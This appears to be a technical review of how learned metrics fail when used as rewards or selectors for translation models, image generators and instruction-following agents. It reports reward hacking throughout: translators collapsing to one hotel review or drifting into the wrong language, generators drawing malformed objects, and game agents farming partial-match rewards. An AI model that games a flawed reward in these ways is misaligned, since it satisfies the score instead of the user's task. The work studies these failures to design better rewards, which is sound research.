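
Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to remove the weakness. They took about 61,000 translations that people had scored, altered a number or a name in each, and lowered its score by a fixed penalty. These examples made up roughly 10% of the data they used to retrain COMET. They tried penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

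With the largest penalty, the average drop for an altered number rose from 0.037 to 0.393, exceeding the 0.337 drop for nouns. The retrained metric agreed with human judgements about as well as before, but the translations selected with it improved much less than its sensitivity to altered numbers. Number matching in the MBR outputs rose from 90.3% to 92.7% for German–English and from 89.1% to 90.2% for English–German, both still below the figures for BLEU.

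One reason may be that the training examples contained names with a letter added, removed or changed, but none in which another name replaced the whole name. After retraining, the average drop in score for a misspelt name had risen from 0.05 to 0.37, while the drop for a different person's name had risen only from 0.11 to 0.27, so COMET now penalised a misspelling more than the wrong person's name. It had learned to detect the alterations in its training examples better than it had learned the general rule that names must match. The grammar reward in captioning carried a similar risk because its training also relied on a fixed set of ways to damage a sentence. The sensitivity analysis used the same kinds of alteration as the retraining, so it probably overstated how well the retraining would work on a translator's own mistakes.

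Amrhein and Sennrich suspect a different cause. COMET is built on XLM-R, a language model trained on text in many languages, and XLM-R may give different numbers, and different rare words such as names, very similar representations. Further training might not easily undo this. They did not test the idea by looking for numbers in the representations. The tenfold rise in sensitivity doesn't show whether XLM-R already distinguished them, because the retraining also changed most of its parameters and could have created the distinction. The human scores might also be the cause. If judges often failed to mark down wrong numbers, COMET would have learned to ignore them too. More planted data did not help, and the gains in sensitivity shrank beyond the initial 10%.

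### Training finds a hotel review

Selection can return only what the translation model already writes. Training can move the model towards outputs it would almost never have produced. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, fine-tuned translation models on six metrics in turn, using minimum risk training. For each source sentence x with human translation y, this method minimizes

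Σ P(ŷ | x) Δ(ŷ, y),

where P is the model's probability for a candidate ŷ, and Δ is a loss that falls as the metric's score rises. The sum runs over 12 candidates from beam search, and there is no KL penalty. The table shows results for English–German, at the point where each optimized metric reached its peak. All changes are percentages of the score before this training, and a fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

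| Metric optimized | Its own score | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| COMET | +13.4 | −14.8 | +13.4 |
| UniTE | +19.1 | −31.7 | +2.7 |
| BLEURT | +15.0 | −100.0 | −435.0 |
| BARTScore | +92.2 | −100.0 | −574.4 |

The sixth metric, BLEU, did not improve under further training. BLEURT is a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference without using the source. After training on it, the translator produced the same German text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. The text praises a hotel's location and helpful staff. For another 386 sentences, the translator produced a version that differs only in the spelling of one word. The two versions together account for more than a third of the test set. BLEURT scores this text 0.87 when the reference is "123" and 0.90 when it is "a".

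Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation data, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suggest that BLEURT scores these sentences highly for a related reason, since its own training data came partly from the same kind of source. Training on BLEURT damaged translations from English into German and Chinese, but when the target was English, the other metrics stayed steady or improved. When the model was trained for German–English with BARTScore, which measures how probable one text is given another, its most frequent outputs consisted of the word "Mallorca!" over and over.

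The model trained on COMET did not collapse in any comparable way. BLEU fell by about 15%, but UniTE rose by about 11%, which fits a translator that kept the meaning but changed the wording. However, UniTE may not be an independent check, because it is built on XLM-R like COMET, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same language model tend to move together. COMET also peaked after 550 training steps and BLEURT after 5,750, so the model trained on BLEURT had far longer to drift. None of these measurements included a count of wrong numbers, so COMET's weakness with numbers could still have affected the translations.

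### Missed errors and undeserved scores

COMET gives a translation with the wrong year nearly the same score as the correct one, so optimization barely favors either. BLEURT, by contrast, scores the hotel review higher than many genuine translations, so training keeps making the review more common, even if it was extremely rare at first.

The two faults also take different evidence to detect. Any reader can see that a hotel review is not a translation of a news report, and most other metrics give it a low score. A wrong year can appear in a fluent sentence that scores well on several metrics, so someone has to compare the sentence with the source to find the error.

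Yan and colleagues eliminated the repeated text that BLEURT produced by training on the average of BLEURT and a second metric, either BERTScore or COMET. They measured variety by entropy, which reaches 11.55 bits for 3,003 sentences if all of them are different. BLEURT alone gave 6.58 bits, about the variety of 96 equally common sentences, and both combinations gave 11.55. Mixing minimum risk training with ordinary training on human translations, in roughly equal weights, also prevented the collapse, because the human translations continue to train the model to produce sentences that match the source, whatever the metric rewards.

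Averaging metrics helps when they make different mistakes. If two metrics' scores both barely change when a translation confuses who did what to whom, their average barely changes either. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reveal a defect that all the metrics share.

### Newer metrics and human judges

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag of Google tested whether later metrics had solved the problem. They drew 128 translations per sentence from the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro and used one metric at a time to choose among them. Raters then marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing with one metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, even though other learned metrics scored the chosen translations higher.

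Selecting translations with a single metric also changed the kinds of errors they contained. It tended to improve fluency for widely spoken languages but made accuracy worse for most language pairs. In English–German news, the penalty for accuracy errors rose from 0.65 points per passage with greedy decoding to 1.63 with MetricX, one of Google's metrics. For English–German user reviews, however, it fell from 2.32 to 0.89. Greedy decoding, like beam search, can't stand in for a random sample, so these results don't show whether selection added errors or removed too few.

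In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese reply is that the seller says not yet, but it can go out in the afternoon. MBR with either MetricX or XCOMET, a successor of COMET, chose a translation saying that the seller does not have the item in stock yet, which moves the "not yet" from shipping to stock. When scored against a human translation, this version got 1.000 from XCOMET, and the correct greedy translation got 0.999. MetricX preferred the wrong version more clearly. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because MetricX, when used this way, compares samples only with one another and not with the source, so a translation with invented content can be selected if it is fluent and many samples share the invention.

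Choosing the candidate with the best average rank across several metrics worked better. The most successful combination included both learned metrics and simple ones such as BLEU, and raters judged its translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding. For the reply about shipping, it chose a translation with the right meaning.

Pombal and colleagues found that language models used as judges have the same problem. When they used Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. Metrics did less damage when used to select training data. One small model was trained on 80,000 sentence pairs selected from 10 million with CometKiwi, a metric that needs no reference translation. It reached a BLEU score of 26.2 for English–Chinese, compared with 21.7 when the pairs were chosen at random. The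 metric only selected existing translations and could not reward the new model's own output.

The organizers of WMT, the main machine translation competition, have responded by relying more on human evaluation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that use MBR or similar selection methods. For the following year's competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every submitted system, instead of first using automatic scores to eliminate the weaker ones.

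### Reinforcement learning on current metrics

By 2025, several groups were training language models to translate by reinforcement learning on such metrics. *RIVAL* (2025) describes one system that combines a metric with hand-written rules and another that uses XCOMET to reward individual words. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX, a multilingual language model, with GRPO and a weak KL penalty. Their only reward was the reference-free form of MetricX, which compares a translation with the source alone.

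Training raised the share of outputs in the wrong language from 7.67% to 92.43%. Some outputs merely repeated or paraphrased the source. A separate language-identification program counted the wrong-language outputs, so the figures measure an error that the scorer misses. This error concerns whole sentences rather than their structure, but it shows that a scorer's blind spot can make existing mistakes far more common, not just preserve them.

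Indifference to language cannot explain this rise, so something else must have made the wrong-language outputs score higher. Liu and colleagues trained mainly on language pairs that the model translated poorly, so a good sentence in a familiar language probably outscored a clumsy one in the requested language. In the same way, a scorer that rewards captions for their plain or detailed style can also reinforce the structural errors in them.

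To fix the reward, Liu and colleagues first gave translations in the wrong language the lowest possible score, which reduced their share to 3.96%. The translations were still too long, averaging 79 tokens compared with 62 for human translations. So they added a word-alignment score that matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation and penalizes unmatched words. The average length fell to 65 tokens. Human raters preferred the new model to the original in 51% of comparisons for English–Kannada, with 39% ties, and in 42% for Azerbaijani–Portuguese, with 34% ties.

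The word-alignment repair penalizes dropping a negation during training but barely penalizes swapping the subject and object. The score is the F1 of the word matches, multiplied by 20. Suppose a ten-word source sentence has a correct ten-word translation, with all the words matched one to one. If the translation drops "not", nine words still match, the F1 falls from 1 to about 0.947, and the reward falls by about one point. But if "the dog chases the cat" is translated as "the cat chases the dog", every word still has a match, so the score hardly changes. It may change slightly because the alignment program's word vectors depend on context.

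*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports a milder version of the same failure. Training with only COMET or CometKiwi as the reward raised that metric, but BLEU fell rapidly as the model produced vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. Its remedy was to add BLEU to the reward. BLEU also gives some credit for correct word order, but it penalizes legitimate rewording.

### Negation

Translation metrics have a poor record on negation, though much of the evidence is a few years old. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), which describes a system for finding discrepancies between versions of farm machinery manuals, reviews some of this evidence. In a 2021 competition to detect dangerous translation errors, including removed negations, the best system for English–German reached a Matthews correlation of 0.55, where 1 means perfect detection and 0 means chance. In another test, a strong reference-free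 metric missed antonyms and removed negations. More recently, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) described accurate error detection as a persistent challenge.

Translation models themselves do much better, at least on simple sentences. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, 2026) tested six open language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight". The models preserved polarity almost perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues checked this with rules that detect negation words and, for longer sentences, another language model, rather than with a translation metric.

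They also located negation inside the models by averaging the difference between a model's internal states for 150 negated sentences and for the same sentences without the negation. Adding this average difference while the model translated an English sentence without negation made it insert one 87% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Subtracting it while the model translated a negated sentence removed the negation 77% to 95% of the time. Differences computed from English sentences also worked for the other three languages, though less reliably in some models. These translators therefore represent negation clearly enough for researchers to control it, and the method can produce pairs of translations that differ in little besides negation, which a sensitivity analysis of a metric needs.

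If a translator almost never drops a "not", a metric that can't detect the omission does little harm, because scoring translations with and without the error equally doesn't make the error more common. The risk is greater when the metric also rewards something that accompanies the error, as probably happened with the wrong languages. It is also greater for sentences like the seller's reply, where the translator has to work out from the previous sentence what has not happened yet.

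## Images generated from text under different rewards

Image generators often arrange objects incorrectly, whereas translators rarely drop a negation. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an open model from Stability AI, gets both the objects and their positions right for only about a quarter of prompts such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear", which leaves many errors that training on a reward could remove. Several groups have trained this model on different rewards, so one can compare scorers on the same generator.

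### Training a generator on a score

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in a series of small steps. At each step, a neural network takes the noisy picture and the prompt and predicts a slightly cleaner picture. DDPO, the method introduced in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), treats these steps as a sequence of decisions. The program draws each new picture at random from a bell-shaped distribution around the network's prediction, so it can calculate the probability p of every step it took. The scorer rates only the finished picture, and training moves the network's parameters in the direction

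r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c),

where c is the prompt, xₜ the picture with t steps left, x₀ the finished picture and r its score. The steps that led to high-scoring pictures gain probability relative to those that led to low-scoring ones.

SD3.5-M uses a newer design called flow matching, in which the initial noise fully determines the picture. Reinforcement learning needs variation to find better outputs, so *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds fresh noise at every step and corrects for it to keep the overall distribution of pictures the same. It then applies GRPO to groups of pictures made from the same prompt. A KL penalty compares the network's prediction at each step with the reference policy's.

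Every step gets the same credit for the final score. But Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* that early steps decide the layout and late steps decide the details. If a picture has the bench on the wrong side of the bear but scores well for its lighting, training also reinforces the early steps that misplaced the bench.

### What the scorers measure

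CLIPScore is the same CLIP similarity used as a reward for captioners. Preference models start from an image-text model and learn from people's choices between two pictures made from the same prompt. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. ImageReward builds on BLIP and combines text and image features through cross-attention before it computes a score. People choose pictures for their beauty as well as for how well they match the prompt, so the preference models' scores reflect both.

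Structured scorers check a picture against a list of requirements. The GenEval benchmark runs an object detector on the picture, then checks the number, colours and positions of the objects. Liu and colleagues turned these checks into a reward that gives part of the credit for the right number of objects and the rest for the right position or colour.

SpatialReward, a scorer from 2026, also handles freely worded prompts. A language model first breaks the prompt into requirements. Detectors then locate the objects and estimate their colour, orientation and depth. A vision-language model uses these results to reason about the relations between the objects.

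To find an object's colour, SpatialReward crops the picture to that object and has CLIP choose among colour names. This avoids CLIP's weakness at binding colours to objects. If the detector's crop contains just the vase, CLIP only has to name a colour.

### The same generator under six rewards

In *SpatialReward*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained SD3.5-M with six different rewards, one per run. Every run used Flow-GRPO with the same settings and the same 100,000 prompts about spatial relations, which GPT-4o generated. The rewards included the scorers above, a program that reads text in pictures, a general vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL), and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to rate pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures that passed each test.

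| Reward | Two objects | Position | Colour binding | Complex relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 79 | 28 | 58 | 22 |
| Text reader | 87 | 33 | 58 | 23 |
| PickScore | 94 | 31 | 62 | 28 |
| ImageReward | 92 | 70 | 77 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 58 | 24 | 55 | 30 |
| UnifiedReward | 98 | 81 | 78 | 40 |
| SpatialReward | 99 | 98 | 91 | 43 |

The first three tests come from GenEval. "Two objects" requires only that both named objects appear, while the next two also require the objects to have the right positions or the right colours. The last column comes from SpatRelBench, which Zhou and colleagues built.

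PickScore improved position by only three points, less than the five points from the text reader, which has no information about where objects are. Two measurements of the untrained model also differ by more than three points. Liu and colleagues report 24% for position and 52% for colour binding, while Zhou and colleagues report 28% and 58%.

However, PickScore did make the generator draw both objects more often, which affects the share of pictures with the right objects in the wrong places. Subtracting the position score from the two-object score gives an estimate of this share, which rises from 51% to 63% of all pictures. The estimate is rough because the two tests use different prompts, but it matches the pattern of the best-of-n example with the swapped caption. Among pictures that contain both objects, the share with misplaced objects hardly changes, from about 65% to 67%.

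ImageReward more than doubled the position score, although it is a preference model too. This counts against the common claim, made for example in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026), that preference models cannot judge complex spatial relations. Cross-attention may explain part of the difference, because it lets ImageReward relate a phrase to parts of the picture before reducing everything to one number. But the two models also learned from different data, and Zhou and colleagues report one run for each, so the architecture may not be the cause. ImageReward also lowered the counting score from 59% to 52%, while PickScore raised it to 77%.

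Training on Qwen2.5-VL's scores made three of the four results worse. The position score fell by only four points while the two-object score fell by 21, so the generator seems to have left out objects rather than placed them less accurately. SpatialReward also uses this vision-language model, but gives it the detectors' findings. Without those detectors, training on SpatialReward gave an overall GenEval score of 70.3%, compared with 95.2% for the full version and 67% for the untrained generator. Removing the step-by-step reasoning instead lowered the full version's score only to 94.2%.

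Testing the reward models on a fixed set of pictures would not have predicted these differences. On 500 pictures that people had labelled as spatially right or wrong, CLIPScore agreed with the labels 68% of the time, ImageReward 70%, UnifiedReward 72% and SpatialReward 79%. ImageReward's small lead over CLIPScore is weak evidence of how the two would perform as rewards, and Zhou and colleagues did not train a generator on plain CLIPScore.

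### PickScore and object detection in other experiments

Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on the GenEval checks and, separately, on PickScore, but did not report GenEval results for the PickScore run. Savani and colleagues trained on PickScore with GenEval's prompts and reported the results. They also varied guidance, a common technique that makes a picture follow the prompt more closely by exaggerating the prompt's effect on each step. The figures are again percentages.

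| Guidance | Reward | Two objects | Position | Colour binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 78 | 24 | 52 |
| Standard | PickScore | 82 | 24 | 59 |
| Standard | PickScore, credit by step | 85 | 29 | 59 |
| Standard | GenEval checks | 99 | 99 | 86 |
| Off | None | 23 | 5 | 8 |
| Off | PickScore | 73 | 21 | 35 |

With standard guidance, PickScore again had no effect on position but improved colour binding by seven points. Savani and colleagues' method, which credits each step with the improvement it made to the predicted final picture, raised position by five points with the same scorer. The gain is small, but it suggests that some of the failure comes from how training uses the score.

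The changes were larger in the runs without guidance. The position score rose fourfold, from 5% to 21%, but the share of pictures containing both objects also rose, from 23% to 73%. By the same subtraction as before, the share with the right objects in the wrong places nearly tripled, from about 18% to 52%. Among pictures containing both objects, misplacement fell only slightly, from about 78% to 71%, so the fourfold rise overstates the improvement in spatial understanding.

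Training with the GenEval checks as the reward raised the position score to 99%, but the same program served as both reward and benchmark. Better evidence comes from a version that Liu and colleagues trained on 60 types of object and tested on 20 others. Its position score rose from 26% to 84% and its colour binding score from 47% to 77%, so it had learned something about arrangement that carried over to new objects.

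They also tested the main model on T2I-CompBench++, which uses a different detector for positions and a question-answering model for attributes. The score for left, right and similar relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, and the score for depth rose from 0.374 to 0.447. Colour improved from 0.799 to 0.838, while texture, which the reward did not cover, fell from 0.734 to 0.724. The score for non-spatial relations, such as who is holding or chasing what, rose only from 0.315 to 0.320. But the benchmark measures those relations with CLIPScore, which might not register even a large change in how often the generator swapped roles.

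The GenEval checks don't measure image quality, which the KL penalty helped preserve. The overall GenEval score reached 95% with or without the penalty, but an independent rating of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. Here the penalty mainly preserves the model's habit of drawing clear pictures, while with PickScore it may mainly preserve the habit of putting the bench on the wrong side.

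### Plain CLIP as the scorer

*Getting Space Right* (2026) used CLIP and five other scorers to select among SD3.5-M's pictures, without training the generator. Selection barely changed the average score over ten categories, which was 70.8% without it and between 70.5% and 71.3% with it. With all six scorers, scores rose slightly for attributes and fell slightly for position. The position score fell from 66.6% to 65.5% with CLIP and to 65.1% with ImageReward. Differences this small could be chance, but these results offer no sign that any of the scorers can pick out the pictures with the right layout.

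The ImageReward result is hard to reconcile with the large gain in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The prompts were different, and a scorer that recognizes "left of" in a short prompt may miss it in a complicated one. Training can also build up a slight preference over thousands of updates, whereas selection applies it once, to a limited set of pictures.

Training on CLIP did help in one experiment. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) trained a generator of a different design with a CLIP reward and reports notable improvements in counting and attribute binding. It attributes them to GRPO, which only needs the scorer to rank the pictures in a group correctly, not to score each one accurately. That is true, but if the scorer gives two pictures the same score, GRPO cannot train the generator to prefer one over the other.

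To support its explanation, the paper paired correct pictures of N items with prompts for half or twice as many. This tests sensitivity to number words, which even a bag-of-words model can detect. The test also compares several prompts for one picture, while training compares several pictures for one prompt. The gain in binding, like PickScore's, could come partly from pictures that now contain both objects.

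### Comparing the prompt with near misses

If a scorer rewards attractive pictures, scoring each picture twice can make the reward more sensitive to structure. Suppose the prompt is "a red book and a yellow vase". A correct but dull picture scores 0.30 with this prompt and 0.29 with the colours swapped. An attractive picture of a yellow book and a red vase scores 0.33 with the prompt and 0.34 with the colours swapped. The wrong picture therefore scores 0.03 higher on the prompt alone. If the reward is the first score minus the second, the right picture gets 0.01 and the wrong one gets −0.01. However, if the scorer gives both descriptions the same score for every picture, the reward is always zero and contains no information about binding.

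A student course project at Stanford University tried this in 2026. It first used CLIPScore to compare the true caption of each of 100 photographs with six near misses. The true caption scored highest in 36.0% of cases overall and 17.1% for spatial relations, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The best-scoring near miss averaged 0.3051, slightly above the true caption's 0.3038.

The project then defined its reward as the score of the true caption minus the average score of its near misses, and concluded that this sharpened the signal. But its validation test measured only the plain score. If a photograph has n captions whose scores add up to T, the new reward for a caption with score S is (nS − T)/(n − 1). The captions therefore stay in the same order, and the figure of 36.0% would not change. The subtraction can change the order of different pictures for one prompt, as in the example above,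 but the project did not test that comparison, which is the one that matters in training.

The paper did train Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older generator, on each reward with DDPO. Neither reward changed its T2I-CompBench++ scores much. Attribute binding rose from 0.387 to 0.389 with CLIPScore and 0.392 with the subtraction, and spatial relations rose from 0.274 to 0.288 with CLIPScore and 0.281 with the subtraction. The reward curves also stayed nearly flat during training, which means the generator had hardly begun to optimize either score. Training made only one pass through 5,600 prompts, with a learning rate of one millionth. Razin and colleagues proved that small score differences also slow learning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether CLIPScore would do harm if a generator optimized it thoroughly.

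Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) pushed optimization further in an older paper, *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 with CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward and PickScore as rewards, and showed examples in which too much training worsened both image quality and the match with the prompt. Some images were missing an object, and others had the wrong number of objects or failed to show a relation described in the prompt.

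Their repair, TextNorm, also compares the prompt with near misses, which a language model writes. For a picture y and the prompt c, it replaces the score r(c, y) with

exp(r(c, y)/τ) / Σ exp(r(c′, y)/τ),

where c′ runs over the prompt and its near misses, and τ sets how much small differences count. The result is close to 1 when the prompt scores far above every alternative. In the final version, they apply this to both ImageReward and PickScore and combine the results.

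Kim and colleagues tested the scorers on 27,500 pictures that people had labelled as matching the prompt or not. Their main measure was the probability that a matching picture outscores a non-matching one, which was 0.764 for PickScore. Normalizing over near misses raised it to 0.780, and combining the two scorers raised it to 0.822. Much of the improvement therefore came from the combination. Normalizing over random prompts lowered it to 0.641, because a random prompt does not test the details likely to be wrong.

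In human comparisons after reinforcement learning, the generator trained with TextNorm matched its prompts much more often than those trained on ImageReward or PickScore, but its image quality was somewhat lower. Most of the benchmark's prompts only ask for two objects, such as "a bird and an umbrella", or for a certain number of one object. The results are therefore evidence that TextNorm reduces missing and extra objects, but they provide little evidence about swapped colours or positions.

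### Malformed objects that several scorers miss

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates images piece by piece, as a language model generates text. They used a different reward in each of four runs: HPS, the detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt (ORM), and HPS combined with the detector. All four runs produced malformed objects, such as rackets with impossible shapes, duplicated limbs and a human body that merged into a bear's head. These errors are in how the parts of an object are arranged, which the relations and bindings in the prompt don't specify.

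To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one well-formed and one malformed picture for the same prompt. The table shows which picture got the higher score.

| Scorer | Sound picture | Tie | Malformed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
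| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures the same score in more than 70% of pairs, so they usually do not distinguish a well-formed racket from a twisted one. HPS never produced a tie but was right only 53% of the time. Its preference is close to random with respect to the defect, though it may be systematic in other ways, such as favouring bright colours. Adding HPS to the detector's score does not fix this, because HPS then decides most of the pairs on which the detector ties.

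ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own scorer, a vision-language model whose instructions were tuned on about 200 pictures to detect such defects. During training on the other rewards, scores from ArtifactReward did not rise meaningfully, which suggests that malformed objects stayed about as common. Other aspects of the pictures improved. Realism on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.36 for the original generator to between 0.41 and 0.48. Adding ArtifactReward to the same rewards raised realism to between 0.56 and 0.58.

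The HPS run also gives some evidence of harm. As its HPS score rose, its detector and ORM scores clearly fell, which means the pictures matched their prompts less well. Missing objects, as well as wrong arrangements, could have caused this decline. It does not appear on WISE, where consistency with the prompt rose from 0.24 to 0.30.

### Blind spots of structured scorers

Structured scorers depend on detectors, which make mistakes. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering a generator without retraining it, had GPT-5.5 check 227 pictures that GenEval's program had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. A detector probably rejects correct pictures more often when they show unusual views or crowded scenes, so training on it would favour plain pictures, whereas random rejections would mostly slow learning. Hong and colleagues saw something like this when their generator, trained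 on the detector or on ORM, drew simpler scenes centred on single objects. *EPIC* checked only the failed pictures, so its audit does not show how often the program passes a wrong one, the mistake that would leave structural errors in place.

Geometric rules can also be too crude to capture a relation. Zhou and colleagues note that it is hard to tell "on" from "above" using simple geometry, since the boxes around the objects may look the same. For a dog chasing a cat, the boxes show where the animals are but not which one is fleeing. A reward made only of such checks would give the same score to a picture of the dog chasing the cat and one of the cat chasing the dog whenever the positions fit both.

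Success on short prompts only partly carries over to long ones. Flow-GRPO's model scores 95% on GenEval, but *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (Wi, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that it did only moderately better than the original SD3.5-M on GenEval 2, a successor to the benchmark. It scored 70.9 for individual requirements, compared with 63.7 for the original, and 21.8 for whole prompts, compared with 15.8.

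Wi and colleagues think part of the problem is how developers combine rewards. If a prompt asks for a spider and three grey hammers, a reward that adds up the separate checks can rise because the spider appears more often, even if the hammers get worse. Their method calculates how the checks correlate across a group of pictures and gives more weight to checks that tend to fail when others succeed.

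They trained SD3.5-M this way and counted how often a picture met every requirement of its prompt. The untrained model scored 26.7%. Separate rewards with standard training prompts gave 27.1%, and new prompts that covered more combinations raised this to 35.3%. The new weighting added less, bringing the score to 39.1%. The training prompts also mattered in *Getting Space Right*. Its structured reward scored 67.0% on spatial questions with SD3.5-M, slightly behind two rival rewards at 67.3% and 68.4%, but reached 69.5% with curriculum learning, which changes the order of the training prompts.

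## Agents rewarded for following instructions

A game-playing agent or a robot arm acts over many steps, and some systems score it along the way by comparing its recent behaviour with a written instruction. The agent can therefore earn reward before it finishes the task, whereas an image generator gets one score for a finished picture.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of reward in three video games. The agent gets a list of sentences describing how to reach its goal, such as "climb down the right ladder" and later "jump to grab the key". One encoder turns the agent's recent frames into a vector, another does the same for the current sentence, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

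The training program scales this number and adds it to the game's own reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The program moves on to the next sentence once the rewards for the current one add up to 2. It keeps the sentences in order but doesn't check that the agent has carried them out. An agent whose behaviour scores 0.5 at every step moves on after four steps, whether or not it has climbed down the ladder. Nothing enforces the order of events within a sentence such as "pick up a tool, then fix a machine".

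Order and completion matter more for an agent following instructions than for a caption. A caption that reverses two events can still be right about everything else, and one that stops early is merely short. But an agent cannot get past a locked door if it hasn't fetched the key first, and it fails the task if it stops early.

### High scores for failed instructions

Huang and colleagues first ran a sensitivity analysis. They took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction and altered one side so that the behaviour no longer satisfied the instruction. In some pairs, they played the frames backwards or put "do not" in front of the instruction. In others, they joined two behaviours and their two instructions, then swapped the order on one side or removed half of it. The altered pairs all kept high scores, although they should have scored like mismatched pairs. The negation result is consistent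 with CLIP's known weakness in handling negation.

The scorers had already trained on similar examples, because Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned CLIP on the games' graphics and included altered pairs as wrong answers. One scorer, Pixl2R, receives only the latest frame, so it can detect the order of events only from traces they leave in that frame. The other, ELLM-, receives a series of frames.

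The scorers looked much better on held-out expert play. In Crafter, a survival game, about 98% of the behaviours that passed the reward threshold matched their instructions. But a learning agent does many things that experts never do, and the scorers were less reliable on those.

### Worse than no added reward

The other two games were the Atari adventure Montezuma's Revenge and a Minigrid task in which the agent must touch objects in a given order. All agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Some also received DEIR, an exploration bonus for new observations. Each score below is the agent's success rate averaged over the instructions.

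| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Exploration bonus and Pixl2R | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Exploration bonus and ELLM- | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In Minigrid and Crafter, agents with a similarity reward did worse than agents with no added reward. In Minigrid, agents with no added reward scored 24.9. ELLM-'s score there has an uncertainty of ±10, so the difference may be due to chance, but Pixl2R's uncertainty is only ±2.4. No agent got far in Montezuma's Revenge.

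The exploration bonus more than doubled the Minigrid score, but adding Pixl2R eliminated the gain. This suggests that agents found behaviour that roughly matched an instruction, kept collecting reward for it and stopped searching for better behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, they favoured easy actions such as moving in one direction, and they earned reward for falling off cliffs.

The scorers' insensitivity to order and completion caused only part of the harm to performance. The scorers also handled Minigrid's abstract graphics poorly and missed many real successes. In Crafter, the instructions led towards mining a diamond and didn't cover what to do when zombies attacked, so even a perfect scorer might have lowered the result.

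### A reward that ignores order

An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of order. It first appeared in *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023). Its simulated scorers read the agent's position directly from the game, which rules out image-recognition errors. The agents played three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge with a different exploration bonus, RND. The experiment measured learning speed as the area under the learning curve.

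| Simulated reward | Reached the goal (%) | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.550 |
| Exact matches, in order | 100 | 0.608 |
| Partial matches too, in order | 73.3 | 0.183 |
| Matches in any order | 16.7 | 0.051 |

In one room, the agent has to fetch a key and return to a door near its starting point. When the reward did not depend on the order of the instructions, the agent kept walking to the door, which earned the reward for the last instruction, and never fetched the key it needed to get out. Following all the instructions in order would have earned more, but the agent did not discover that in time, even with the exploration bonus.

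The 2023 definitions suggest that the order-blind reward also accepted partial matches, so the fairest comparison is with the 73.3% above it. If each room had ten runs, one for each random seed that Huang and colleagues list, successful runs fell from 22 to 5 out of 30. This is strong evidence that an order-blind reward can stop an agent from learning a task it would otherwise learn. It does not show how much of the damage in the first table came from order-blindness, because in those experiments the training program enforced the order of the sentences.

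### Undeserved and missed rewards

A *false positive reward* is a reward for behaviour that does not satisfy the instruction, and a false negative is a missing reward for behaviour that does. Huang and colleagues compared the two by adding each kind of error to a perfect scorer. One version failed to reward a certain percentage of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of places on the map. The false positives lowered the agent's final score more than the false negatives did.

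However, the two percentages are not equivalent. Suppose a map has 1,000 places and ten subgoals worth one point each. At 20%, the agent misses 2 points in the first version and receives 20 undeserved points in the second. The simulated rewards give better evidence. Agents given no instruction reward, which amounts to missing every success, always reached the goal, while agents with false positives often failed.

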